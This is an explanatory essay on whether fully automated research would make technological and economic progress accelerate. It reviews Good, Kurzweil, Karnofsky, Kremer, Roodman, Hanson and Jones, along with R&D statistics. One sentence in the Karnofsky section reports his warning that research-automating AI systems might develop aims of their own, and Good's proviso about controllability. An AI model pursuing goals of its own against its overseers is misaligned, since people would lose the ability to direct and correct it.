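# Would automating research make civilisation's progress accelerate?

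## What is the claim that automated research would make progress accelerate?

Fully automated research is scientific and technical work that machines carry out without needing people for any essential step. Since the late 1950s, writers have argued that it would make civilisation as a whole advance faster, and some have argued that progress would then keep accelerating. Mathematicians and computer scientists proposed the idea first. Economists took it up later because their growth models already treated new ideas as the main source of lasting gains in living standards. The claim covers medicine, energy and manufacturing as much as computing, and AI research that improves AI is one way it might come true.

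### The argument in steps

No single text sets out the whole argument. Put together from its main versions, it runs like this:

1. Progress follows a regular law. Each advance supplies tools and knowledge for the next, so the pace depends in a stable way on what people already know and on how much effort they put into adding to it.
2. People have only ever put a small share of their time and resources into that effort.
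3. If machines can do research, the effort can grow enormously, because it takes far less time to build or copy a machine than to raise and train a scientist.
4. Progress will therefore speed up.

One objection to premise 1 is that history shows several different regimes of growth, not one law. Premise 2 depends partly on what is counted. The share is small when only paid research is counted, but adding schooling, tinkering in workshops and learning on the job makes it larger and leaves it less room to grow. Sceptics of premise 3 reply that research takes patients, test plants and waiting time as well as thought. If so, one necessary task that improves slowly, a weak link, would limit total output however many machine researchers there were.

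The conclusion in step 4 follows only if we also assume that extra effort produces extra progress, and continues to do so as discoveries become harder to make. Economists who find that ideas are getting harder to come by dispute this assumption. So do those who think science and technology are approaching maturity, meaning that people have already made the most accessible discoveries. One can also accept every step of the argument and still expect the speed-up to be short because of saturation, the levelling off of growth as technology nears a ceiling.

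### What counts as progress

In this argument, progress means improvement in technology, which economists define broadly as the whole stock of methods people use to turn labour, materials and energy into things they want. The rate of progress is the percentage by which that stock improves in a year. Nobody can observe the stock directly, so everyone uses proxies.

The usual measure of progress is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If it rises by 1%, the same workers with the same machines make 1% more. Economists calculate it by taking the growth of output and subtracting what extra labour and capital account for. It therefore also includes the effects of better management, idle factories restarting and errors in the price statistics. It leaves out discoveries that nobody has yet used and most benefits that nobody pays for.

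Output per person has a much longer record, covering centuries for which no one can reconstruct the capital stock. But it can rise without any new invention, when a country builds more machines or copies methods from abroad. Total output has the same problem. Therefore, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used 2% a year in *This Can't Go On*, his guess for growth in the most developed economies, instead of the higher world figure, which includes poor countries catching up. He also conceded that nobody can chart the advance of science as simply as economic growth.

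A third approach is to follow one technology closely. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. This shows clear acceleration in computers, but it is less clear evidence about civilisation as a whole, since American output per person kept growing at roughly 2% a year throughout. Counting inventions has a similar limitation. The economist Barkley Rosser, in a reader's comment at Econlib (2005), allowed that patent numbers might support a doubling in the rate of innovation, but pointed out that productivity need not grow any faster as a result if additional research brings diminishing returns.

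### Four meanings of "faster"

Suppose that machines begin to do research in an economy whose technology improves by 2% a year, and so doubles every 35 years. They might solve a backlog of neglected problems and then add nothing more, in which case technology would reach a higher level and growth would return to 2%. Or they might cause a one-time speed-up, in which the rate of progress rises to 4% and then stays there or slowly falls. Acceleration is a stronger outcome, in which the rate keeps rising and each doubling takes less time than the last. In economists' models, explosive growth is acceleration so strong that technology reaches infinity at a finite date. The table gives invented but typical figures for each outcome.

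| Outcome | 1st doubling (years) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Higher level only (a jump of one quarter at the start) | 24 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| One-time speed-up (from 2% to 4%) | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Acceleration | 35 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Explosive growth | 35 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The bottom two rows are identical for the first two doublings, so an observer living through them could not tell which was under way. They differ from the third doubling onward. In the acceleration row, the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so technology is finite at every date. In the explosive row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 70 years.

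A short equation covers most of these cases:

change in A = k × A^r

Here A is the level of technology, the change is the amount added in a year, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly existing technology helps to produce more. Dividing both sides by A gives the rate of progress, k × A^(r−1), which rises as technology advances if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If r is one half, technology still grows forever, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady. If r is 2, technology follows the explosive row of the table. Any fixed r above 1 takes technology to infinity by a finite date, but that date may be distant. With r at 1.1 and a first doubling of 35 years, it is about 520 years away. Acceleration that never becomes explosive requires r to fall towards 1 as technology advances.

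The exponent r combines two effects that later writers separate in what economists call the idea production function: the extent to which better technology increases research effort, and how much harder each further improvement becomes. The argument for acceleration is essentially that automating research would raise r, because better technology does little to increase the number of human scientists but could directly increase the number and quality of machine ones.

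Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that a feedback loop of that kind is not enough for acceleration. When a system's inputs have doubled, it needs twice the output to reinvest to keep growing at the same percentage rate, and more than twice to grow faster. Their test is therefore how many times output doubles for each doubling of all the effort so far. They call this ratio, the returns to research, r. It is a different number from the exponent r in the equation above, but both have a threshold of 1. Human population passed the test for a long time. By their figures, it took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. They also distinguish the initial jump in speed when machines take over from any later acceleration, and they expect every period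 of acceleration to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve.

### From Good to Kurzweil

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, had the main idea by the end of the 1950s. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) forecast an "explosive development in science", with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. He explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. This is a claim about speed, so a large enough one-time speed-up would satisfy it.

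The most quoted version of the claim is in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century; in 1962 he had guessed 1978.

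Good's argument is incomplete as a deduction. It shows that each machine could produce a better successor, but not how much better, or how long the work would take. Each generation could take twice as long to design as the last without contradicting Good's premises, and then there would be no explosion. The argument also lacks a step from clever machines to progress in general. An editor of the 1962 volume pointed this out in a note to Good's chapter, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks like a poor choice, but the objection does not depend on it.

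Twenty years after Good's paper, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled the loop mathematically in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In his equations, machine computer scientists make computing cheaper, which makes more of them affordable. The equations reach infinity at a finite date, and Solomonoff took this as a sign that they break down before then.

Kurzweil made the loop universal with his law of accelerating returns, which covers both biological evolution and technology. The law rests on two feedbacks. The more capable methods from one stage help to create the next stage, and people put more resources into a process as it becomes more cost-effective. The second feedback is an early form of premise 3. Kurzweil used the law to make his best-known forecast, that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of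 the year 2000.

Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress could come from fast but steady growth, without acceleration. *How Much Progress?*, a critical blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, complained that his meaning of "progress" was unclear and calculated that the number implies growth of about 7% a year, a doubling every decade. If the amount of progress made in a year doubles each decade, the level of technology also ends up doubling each decade, which is steady growth with r equal to 1. That rate would be more than three times the long-run growth rate of the most developed economies. Kurzweil also claimed acceleration, saying that the rate of exponential growth itself grows. He did not claim explosive growth, and wrote that even at what he called the Singularity, growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

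### Karnofsky's version

The most explicit modern statement of the claim is Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). It introduces the term PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many. It need not match people at anything else, so Karnofsky could leave aside the argument over what counts as artificial general intelligence.

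He first illustrated how ordinary machine learning might produce such a thing with a deliberately impractical example, in which an AI plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". The moves include reading papers and designing experiments or manufacturing processes, and a panel of human judges scores the results. He expected the real route to be piecemeal. Developers would train some systems to write papers or criticise blueprints, others to manage those systems, and others to judge whether a paper was original or contained errors. Some would first acquire general skills, such as learning from a textbook, and then learn a science much as a student does. Each would be commercially useful, and eventually a set of them could do all the work that had needed a person. He warned in the same essay that systems trained like this might develop aims of their own.

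Karnofsky argues that computers have not already set off an explosion because people still do some of the necessary work, which is why the word "every" matters. Computers help with innovation, but the slowly growing supply of human minds limits it. PASTA systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds and look for cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems.

Karnofsky took the model for this from economic history. His companion essay *The Duplicator*, about a machine that copies people, describes a loop that he thinks drove growth for most of the past: more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In his toy example, two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles production, so there are now eight units and, in time, eight people. Each of those eight people has an idea that raises production by only half, but together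 their ideas take it from 8 units to about 205. Over the last few hundred years, richer people began to have fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. Output kept rising but population no longer rose with it, which on this account is why growth stopped accelerating and settled at a roughly constant rate. Machines that do research would restore the loop, because more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

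In the summary of his Cold Takes essay series, *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky wrote that productivity goes to infinity this century in standard growth models with fully automated innovation. Because atoms and energy would run out, he forecast that the economy would instead double every year, or even every month, on its way to those limits. In the terms used above, he predicted acceleration followed by saturation, although the model is explosive.

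The new loop would speed up progress as the old one did only if two conditions hold. The first, which Karnofsky himself stated in a footnote, is that the number of minds must grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. The second is that the labour to put new ideas to use must grow along with the ideas. The old loop met this condition because each extra person could do physical work as well as think. A system that automates only research adds ideas but not this labour, so people or other machines still have to build the factories.

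## Does history show a law of progress?

The argument for acceleration starts from the premise that progress has followed a regular law. Writers have proposed several such laws since the nineteenth century, and the laws differ on what drives progress and whether it can stop. Economists later tested one of these laws against estimates of population and output going back to the Stone Age.

### George, Adams and Kurzweil

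In *The Law of Human Progress* (1879), the American economist Henry George looked for a law that would explain why societies stagnate and collapse as well as why they advance. He argued that people advance in proportion to the mental power they spend on extending knowledge, improving methods and bettering social conditions. Each person has a limited amount of mental power, and much of it is spent on maintenance and conflict instead. For George, maintenance included preserving earlier advances as well as staying alive, and conflict included every attempt to gain at other people's expense, along with the effort of resisting. He compared society to a boat, whose speed depends on how hard the crew work at propelling it, not on how hard they work at bailing or fighting each other.

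People who live and trade together can divide the work, which frees mental power for improvement. But George thought that growing societies also tend to concentrate land and power in a few hands. The poor then use their mental power on survival, while the rich use theirs on luxury, war and defending their position, until progress stops or reverses. He believed this had happened to every earlier civilisation. His law therefore gives no reason to expect progress to continue, let alone accelerate, unless people remain connected and roughly equal. He did not claim that the law was scientifically precise.

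The American historian Henry Adams, in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), thought progress depended much less on how people behave. He pictured the human mind as a comet falling towards the sun, pulled faster and faster by forces it could not resist. He used coal as his measure. By his rough figures, the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power at the end as at the start. He checked this against ocean steamers. Halving the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ship once a decade back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

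Doubling every ten years is fast but steady growth, at about 7% a year. The acceleration in Adams's law comes from his assumption that doublings took longer before 1800, perhaps 25 or 50 years, which he admitted was a guess. He predicted that Americans living in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. A century of ten-year doublings would have multiplied the power in use about a thousandfold, but it grew far less than that.

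Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns explains acceleration by better tools and growing investment, not by an outside force. His appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) puts the law into equations. It first assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give only steady exponential growth. To get acceleration, Kurzweil also assumed that the resources people devote to computing grow exponentially. The growth rate then rises exponentially but never becomes infinite. He rejected equations that do reach infinity because matter and energy appear to be finite and because he thought his data fitted the curve that stays finite.

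The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which fits a young industry better than a whole economy. Computing could grow faster than everything else for decades by taking a larger share of the world's spending, but a whole economy cannot grow that way. A law covering civilisation as a whole therefore needs an account of where the extra resources come from.

### More people, more ideas

For most of history, the extra resource was people. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer built a simple model of the loop that Karnofsky later illustrated with his duplicating machine. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everybody can use one person's invention, and it takes no more work to invent something for a billion users than for a thousand. So doubling the population doubles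 the percentage rate at which technology improves.

The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population grows until the food supply limits it. In Kremer's model, a better plough raises incomes only briefly. More children survive, the land becomes more crowded, and income per person returns to its old level with more people alive. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this step separately in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries whose land differed in productivity. The step also matches the broad historical record. Living standards rose very little for thousands of years, although technology improved and population grew enormously, a pattern that Jones (1999) set out to explain in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*

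Putting the halves together gives

population growth rate = c × population

where c is a constant. If population doubles, so does its growth rate, and the next doubling takes half as long. This is explosive growth, with the exponent r from the earlier equation equal to 2.

Under these conditions population is a better measure of technology than income, because nearly all the gains go into extra people, but it grows faster than technology does. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, population grows three times as fast. He put population growth between the years 1 and 1600 at 0.073% a year. Technology would then have improved by about 0.024% a year, and at that rate it would take nearly 3,000 years to double.

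Kremer tested the equation on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. He found that each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual population growth, and that population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table compares that rule with some of his data.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth in the period that followed (% a year) | Growth by the rule (% a year) |
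|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1600 | 545 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The rule gives the right order of magnitude across a thousandfold range of population. It fails for the fourteenth century, when the Black Death struck, and for the early seventeenth, when the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty cut the populations of central Europe and China. The 92% figure somewhat overstates how well the rule fits, because the last century's large numbers dominate the calculation. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the figure fell to 62%.

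Kremer's other test deals more directly with causes. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have moved ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had nearly 5 people per square kilometre and the most advanced technology. The Americas, with cities, farming and elaborate calendars, had 0.36. Australia's hunter-gatherers numbered about 0.03 per square kilometre. Tasmania had a similar density but lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated that chance alone would rank the five regions' technology in order of their size only once in 120 times.

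Five regions is a small sample, and they differed in more than size, for instance in which plants and animals people could domesticate. The model also gets some quantities badly wrong. When calibrated to the Old World, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the actual figure, and it requires ideas to have flowed about six times as fast as the 37-period test implies. Even so, the comparison rules out the simple alternative that technology speeds up everywhere regardless of how many people are working on it.

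### One curve or several revolutions

The engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve before Kremer did. In 1960 they extended theirs to predict that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumed they were joking.

The most careful statistical version is David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which uses estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In Roodman's model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy raised to a power B, and random shocks continually push growth up or down. A plague or a lucky invention can therefore change everything that comes after it, as it might in real history. B is the earlier exponent r minus 1, so any value above zero makes growth explosive. Roodman estimated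 B at 0.55, which makes each doubling take about two-thirds as long as the one before. Most of the historical figures were close to the middle of the range the model would have predicted from the previous figure.

Starting from world output in 2019, the model projects that output will become infinite in a median year of 2047. The probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman did not take this literally, since infinite output is physically impossible. He suggested that the result might mean that output will rise greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could also collapse.

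The curve overestimates recent growth, which economists can measure best. Without the shocks, its growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left. For an explosion in 2047, world output would have to grow by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. By Roodman's own figures, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of less than 4% a year.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson proposed that history consists of a few long eras of steady growth, each much faster than the last. He fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. One adds the eras together, and the other, which he preferred, lets some transitions be more gradual than others.

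| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest part of the economy from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear interpretation) | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

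The average error was 1.8% for the simple sum, 1.7% for the preferred version, and 10% for the best single curve of von Foerster's type, which reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's versions fit better partly because they have eight adjustable numbers rather than the single curve's three.

Hanson explained the transitions this way: fast-growing industries nearly always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them, but very rarely one transforms the economy instead, and total growth rises to match. He then estimated how fast the economy would grow in a new era that outpaced industry by as much as earlier eras had outpaced their predecessors. His preferred version gave a doubling time of about two weeks. That figure rests on three ratios, one of which compares early human growth with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, and he conceded that the two were not directly comparable.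 The same version implied that world output would be doubling every 12 or 13 years by about 2020, but the actual doubling time was closer to 20 years.

### The break in the loop

Hanson's preferred version and Roodman's curve both imply that growth would have picked up by now, but it has not. The usual explanation is the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as people became richer. Kremer's fuller model includes this transition. In it, population takes time to catch up with better technology, so incomes slowly rise as technology improves faster. Once incomes are high enough, families become smaller and population growth falls.

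Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, put the turning point at about 1880 for economies at the technological frontier. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s, which is why Kremer's rule held for so long.

Growth at the frontier has been steady. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average for 150 years, with the Depression of the 1930s as the only major interruption. Roodman's figure, which starts in 1820, is 1.7%. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers spread during this period, and the number of researchers increased hugely, but none of these changes produced a lasting acceleration. Davidson saw signs that growth was, if anything, slowing. He also noted that growth has been less steady in England and in western Europe as a whole.

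This record is hard to reconcile with Adams or Kurzweil, whose laws predict acceleration regardless of family size. It fits the loop better, since growth stopped accelerating soon after one of the links failed. But this has happened only once, and economists explained it afterwards.

Roodman replied that steady growth is what needs explaining. In standard growth models, output grows at a constant rate only if the economist assumes that something else does, usually technology or population. Population growth is the natural candidate, yet in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income growth hardly changed. He concluded that the past two centuries might be a temporary departure from acceleration, or the beginning of a slowdown. His point weakens any confident forecast that growth will stay at 2% forever, but it doesn't support the 2047 projection.

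### How good are the data?

Almost nobody counted whole populations before the nineteenth century. For earlier dates, Kremer relied mainly on an atlas of population history that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Many of its figures for the years before 1500 are guesses, and McEvedy and Jones often estimated a region's population from their view of its economy. Anyone who uses the figures to show how economies grew is partly reproducing their views.

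The studies also confirm one another less than they seem to. Hanson's output figures came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who combined the same population estimates with a formula for income per person. Angus Maddison's widely used historical statistics also come largely from the same atlas for all dates before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note for *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the long-term future.

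Kremer had a partial answer. McEvedy and Jones seem to have thought that population jumped after great inventions and then levelled off, so any bias in their guesses should have made the data fit his smooth curve less well. He also found that growth rose with population in three other sets of estimates, although one of them had only five data points. These checks make it very likely that growth was much faster in 1900 than in 1000 BC, but they cannot establish the shape of the curve in between, on which Kremer and Roodman disagree with Hanson. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson himself called the data for the foraging and early farming eras "pretty poor".

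Forecasts are especially sensitive to the period of history used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives the dates at which a curve like Roodman's becomes infinite when fitted to different periods. Data from the first five centuries AD give a date between 1700 and 2000, data from the next five give one around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 give one in the late twentieth century.

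### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel rejected the claim that economic growth was roughly proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He collected studies that track ancient populations using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites. They suggested that farming brought bursts of growth in different regions at different times, instead of one smooth rise. He also argued that Kremer's main regression shows only that population growth has increased over time, which was already well known.

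Garfinkel also considered an alternative to Hanson's eras. In the discussion below the post, he said that pre-industrial growth may have been irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed in each era. He found this the most likely of the explanations that don't assume a smooth curve. If he is right, the industrial revolution may have had its own causes, and we can learn little about what comes next from the two thousand years before it.

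Roodman gave the fullest reply in the same discussion, objecting that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Growth can explode with any B above zero, even if it is not exactly proportional to size. Roodman also defended the regression because Kremer had checked whether it missed in the same direction many times in a row, as a curve of the wrong shape tends to do. The check is not very reassuring, because Kremer's main result scored 1.10 on the standard measure of such runs, where 2 means there are none. Kremer thought a change in the pattern around 200 BC might be responsible.

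When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate revolutions, and that these may all be over. But he denied that this makes another acceleration less likely, since Hanson's eras suggest an even more abrupt one. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* also treats a still faster era as possible on Hanson's view. However, Hanson's series contains only two transitions between human economies, too few to show whether a third is due.

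### A mechanism with conditions

The evidence does not establish a law in Adams's sense, meaning a pace that continues whatever people do. The 150 steady years are the best-measured part of the record, and they contradict such a law. The older data seem to support it but are too rough to show whether progress followed one curve or several jumps.

History supports a mechanism that works only under certain conditions better than it supports a law of progress. Growth can accelerate when extra output produces more minds and they find new ideas faster than ideas become harder to find. Kremer's separated regions are the strongest evidence that population size mattered, and the timing of the demographic transition is consistent with it. As George argued, a larger population adds little if its members spend their effort on survival or on fighting each other. The mechanism may also, as Garfinkel suggests,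 have been only one influence among many, and too weak for its effect to be visible amid wars and epidemics for centuries at a time.

Davidson weighed the two trends in a similar way. Looking only at the historical record, he would neither rule out growth above 30% a year by 2100 nor confidently expect it. He gave more weight to the steady 2% trend for the near future, because its data are recent and good, and increasing weight to the accelerating series for longer periods.

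## How much of civilisation's effort has gone into progress?

The mechanism that history supports depends on people looking for new ideas. Premise 2 of the argument is that very little human effort has gone into this, and official figures support it. In 2023 the world spent 1.92% of its output on research and development (R&D), according to UNESCO data in *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* from the UN Statistics Division. There were 1,486 researchers per million people, or about 12 million in all, counting part-timers as fractions.

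### The official count

R&D's share of world output and the number of researchers have both been rising. The UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO (2025), estimated in its *End of Year Edition* that R&D spending was 1.48% of world output in 2000, 1.6% in 2010 and about 2% in 2024. Output also grew over the period, so real spending on R&D almost tripled. The number of researchers grew by 4.4% a year between 2015 and 2023, fast enough to double every 16 years.

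Effort varies widely between countries. The OECD (2026) put R&D at 2.7% of its mostly rich members' combined output in 2024, unchanged since 2020. Israel spent 6.8% and South Korea 5.1%, while sub-Saharan Africa spends about 0.4%. Researchers made up 1.1% of employment in the average OECD country in 2024, up from 0.8% in 2015, according to a separate OECD (2026) count. Technicians and support staff bring the total to almost 1.6%.

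For earlier decades, Charles Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) uses counts of scientists and engineers working in R&D. They made up about 0.25% of American workers in 1950 and just over 0.75% in 1993. In the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain combined, the share more than quadrupled.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, observed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at that moment. The figure follows from steady exponential growth. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after starting work, the total doubles three times in that span, so seven out of every eight scientists in history are still alive. At UNESCO's growth rate of 4.4%, the share would be about 86%. The share stays the same for as long as the growth rate does,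 so a high share doesn't show that the present is unusual.

Similar arithmetic gives a rough total for all the research ever done. If the number of researchers had always grown by 4.4% a year, they would have done about 280 million years of work in total. If everyone alive today could do research, they would match that in about two weeks.

### What the count leaves out

R&D includes product development as well as discovery. The official definition, which Our World in Data reproduces, covers basic research, applied research and "experimental development", meaning systematic work on new or substantially improved products and processes. Businesses carry out 73% of R&D in the OECD, so much of the total probably goes on developing products such as next year's car models.

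The count also misses a great deal of invention, such as a mechanic finding a quicker way to fit a part. Jones pointed out that the American definition focuses on science and engineering at degree level, and so probably excluded the early work of Bill Gates and Steve Jobs. He later added that starting a firm should arguably count as research, and that most measured R&D is in manufacturing, which employs fewer than 10% of Americans. He found no usable data on the skills people learn at work. R&D also excludes time spent in education, although research depends on it.

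Researchers make up 1.1% of employment, so their number could double about six and a half times before every worker was a researcher. Scientists, engineers and computing professionals together make up about 7% of employment in the OECD, so their number could double fewer than four times, though many of them do no R&D. Henry George's measure, the mental power people devote to improvement of any kind, would be broader still, but nobody has estimated it.

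The count may also exaggerate how fast effort has grown. Jones noted that R&D became more formal over time, so some of the increase may come from relabelling work that engineers and craftsmen were already doing.

### Where American growth came from

American output per hour grew by about 2% a year between 1950 and 1993, while the share of workers doing research tripled. Jones set out to explain why growth stayed steady while research effort rose.

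Jones began with education. The average American adult had about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993. Studies of wages suggest that each extra year makes a worker about 7% more productive, so schooling added roughly 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Most of the rest came from new ideas. Jones assumed that ideas spread freely between countries, so he linked American growth to the number of researchers in all five large economies. That number rose partly because the workforce grew, but mainly because a larger share of it did research.

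*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) repeats the exercise with rounder numbers for output per person. It includes women's entry into paid work and the gains from letting women and Black Americans into occupations that had largely excluded them.

| Source of growth (percentage points a year) | 2002 version, 1950–1993 | 2022 version, since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.63 | 0.5 |
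| Larger share of workers doing research | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Growth of the population or workforce | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in paid work | – | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and resources | – | 0.3 |
| Capital and other changes | 0.08 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Of these sources, only population growth could continue indefinitely. People cannot spend their whole lives in school, and no more than 100% of workers can do research. A rising research share adds to growth. When the share stops rising, progress slows again, though technology remains more advanced than it would otherwise have been. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) calls these forces "inherently temporary". The rise in schooling may already be over, since the proportions of young Americans finishing high school and college have been roughly flat since the 1990s.

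The slowdown could be quick. In one of Jones's examples, technology is growing at 2% a year but can sustain only 1% in the long run. With his estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find across the whole economy, growth falls to 1.5% in 14 years.

The accounting depends on the returns to research, which nobody can observe directly. Jones used one-third in 2022, which means that doubling the number of researchers eventually raises the level of technology by about 26%. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, got 0.38 by dividing the growth rate of ideas, 1.61% a year, by that of researchers, 4.2%. The 2002 paper also tried values as low as 0.05, which cut the contribution of workforce growth from 20% of the total to 3%. In 2022 Jones inferred the rise in the research share instead of measuring it, by fixing the returns at one-third and calculating how fast the share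 must have risen to account for the remaining growth. The exact split is uncertain, but under every value Jones tried, most of the growth came from sources that must run out.

Jones's results support premise 2 but weaken the conclusion people draw from it. The share of people who do research is so small that it could still rise many times over, but it has already risen several times over without any acceleration. On his account, the increase only kept growth steady while ideas became harder to find. For progress to speed up, research effort would have to grow faster than it did before, and it was already growing by 4.8% a year in the five large economies.

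### More researchers, or different ones

Governments and firms could devote a larger share of output to research. If the whole world matched Israel's share, R&D would be about 3.4 times as large. At the pace of increase since 2000, reaching that share would take nearly a century.

They could also open research careers to more people. Europe and Northern America have 4,358 researchers per million inhabitants, almost three times the world average, and women make up only 31% of researchers worldwide. Jones uses the phrase "finding new Einsteins" for the search for exceptional people kept out of research by poverty in China and India or by barriers against women. A few of them might contribute far out of proportion to their number.

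Kenny (2023) argued in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* that continuing two centuries of rapid progress requires much more equal access of this kind. World population is approaching a peak, education is levelling off, and new researchers need longer to learn what others already know. Kenny still expected growth in living standards to slow eventually, because wider access adds to a pool of people that will stop growing.

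Machines have no such limit, since firms can build more of them and make each one more capable.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, made the most detailed case that machines could transform the supply of research effort. They measured AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to make the same contribution, and estimated its growth from two trends as they stood in early 2025:

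- The amount of computing hardware available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year.
- The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year.

Combined, these factors would allow 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers every year. The paper's figure for growth in human research effort is 4% a year, close to UNESCO's 4.4%. At these rates, an AI workforce equivalent to 1% of human researchers would overtake them in under 18 months.

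The evidence for the second trend is weaker than for the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrated it with the price of matching an older model's score on a test of general knowledge, which fell 500-fold in less than three years. A cheaper model with the same score is not necessarily as good at research. However, they left out gains from making the models cleverer, which could raise the figure.

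They thought AI would probably match the combined research effort of humans within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. Their forecast covers the ten years after that. In the conservative version, power shortages have stopped growth in the computing used to train models, but better algorithms and more hardware for running models still increase AI research effort fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the aggressive version, AI also speeds up its own improvement, and effort grows 25-fold a year.

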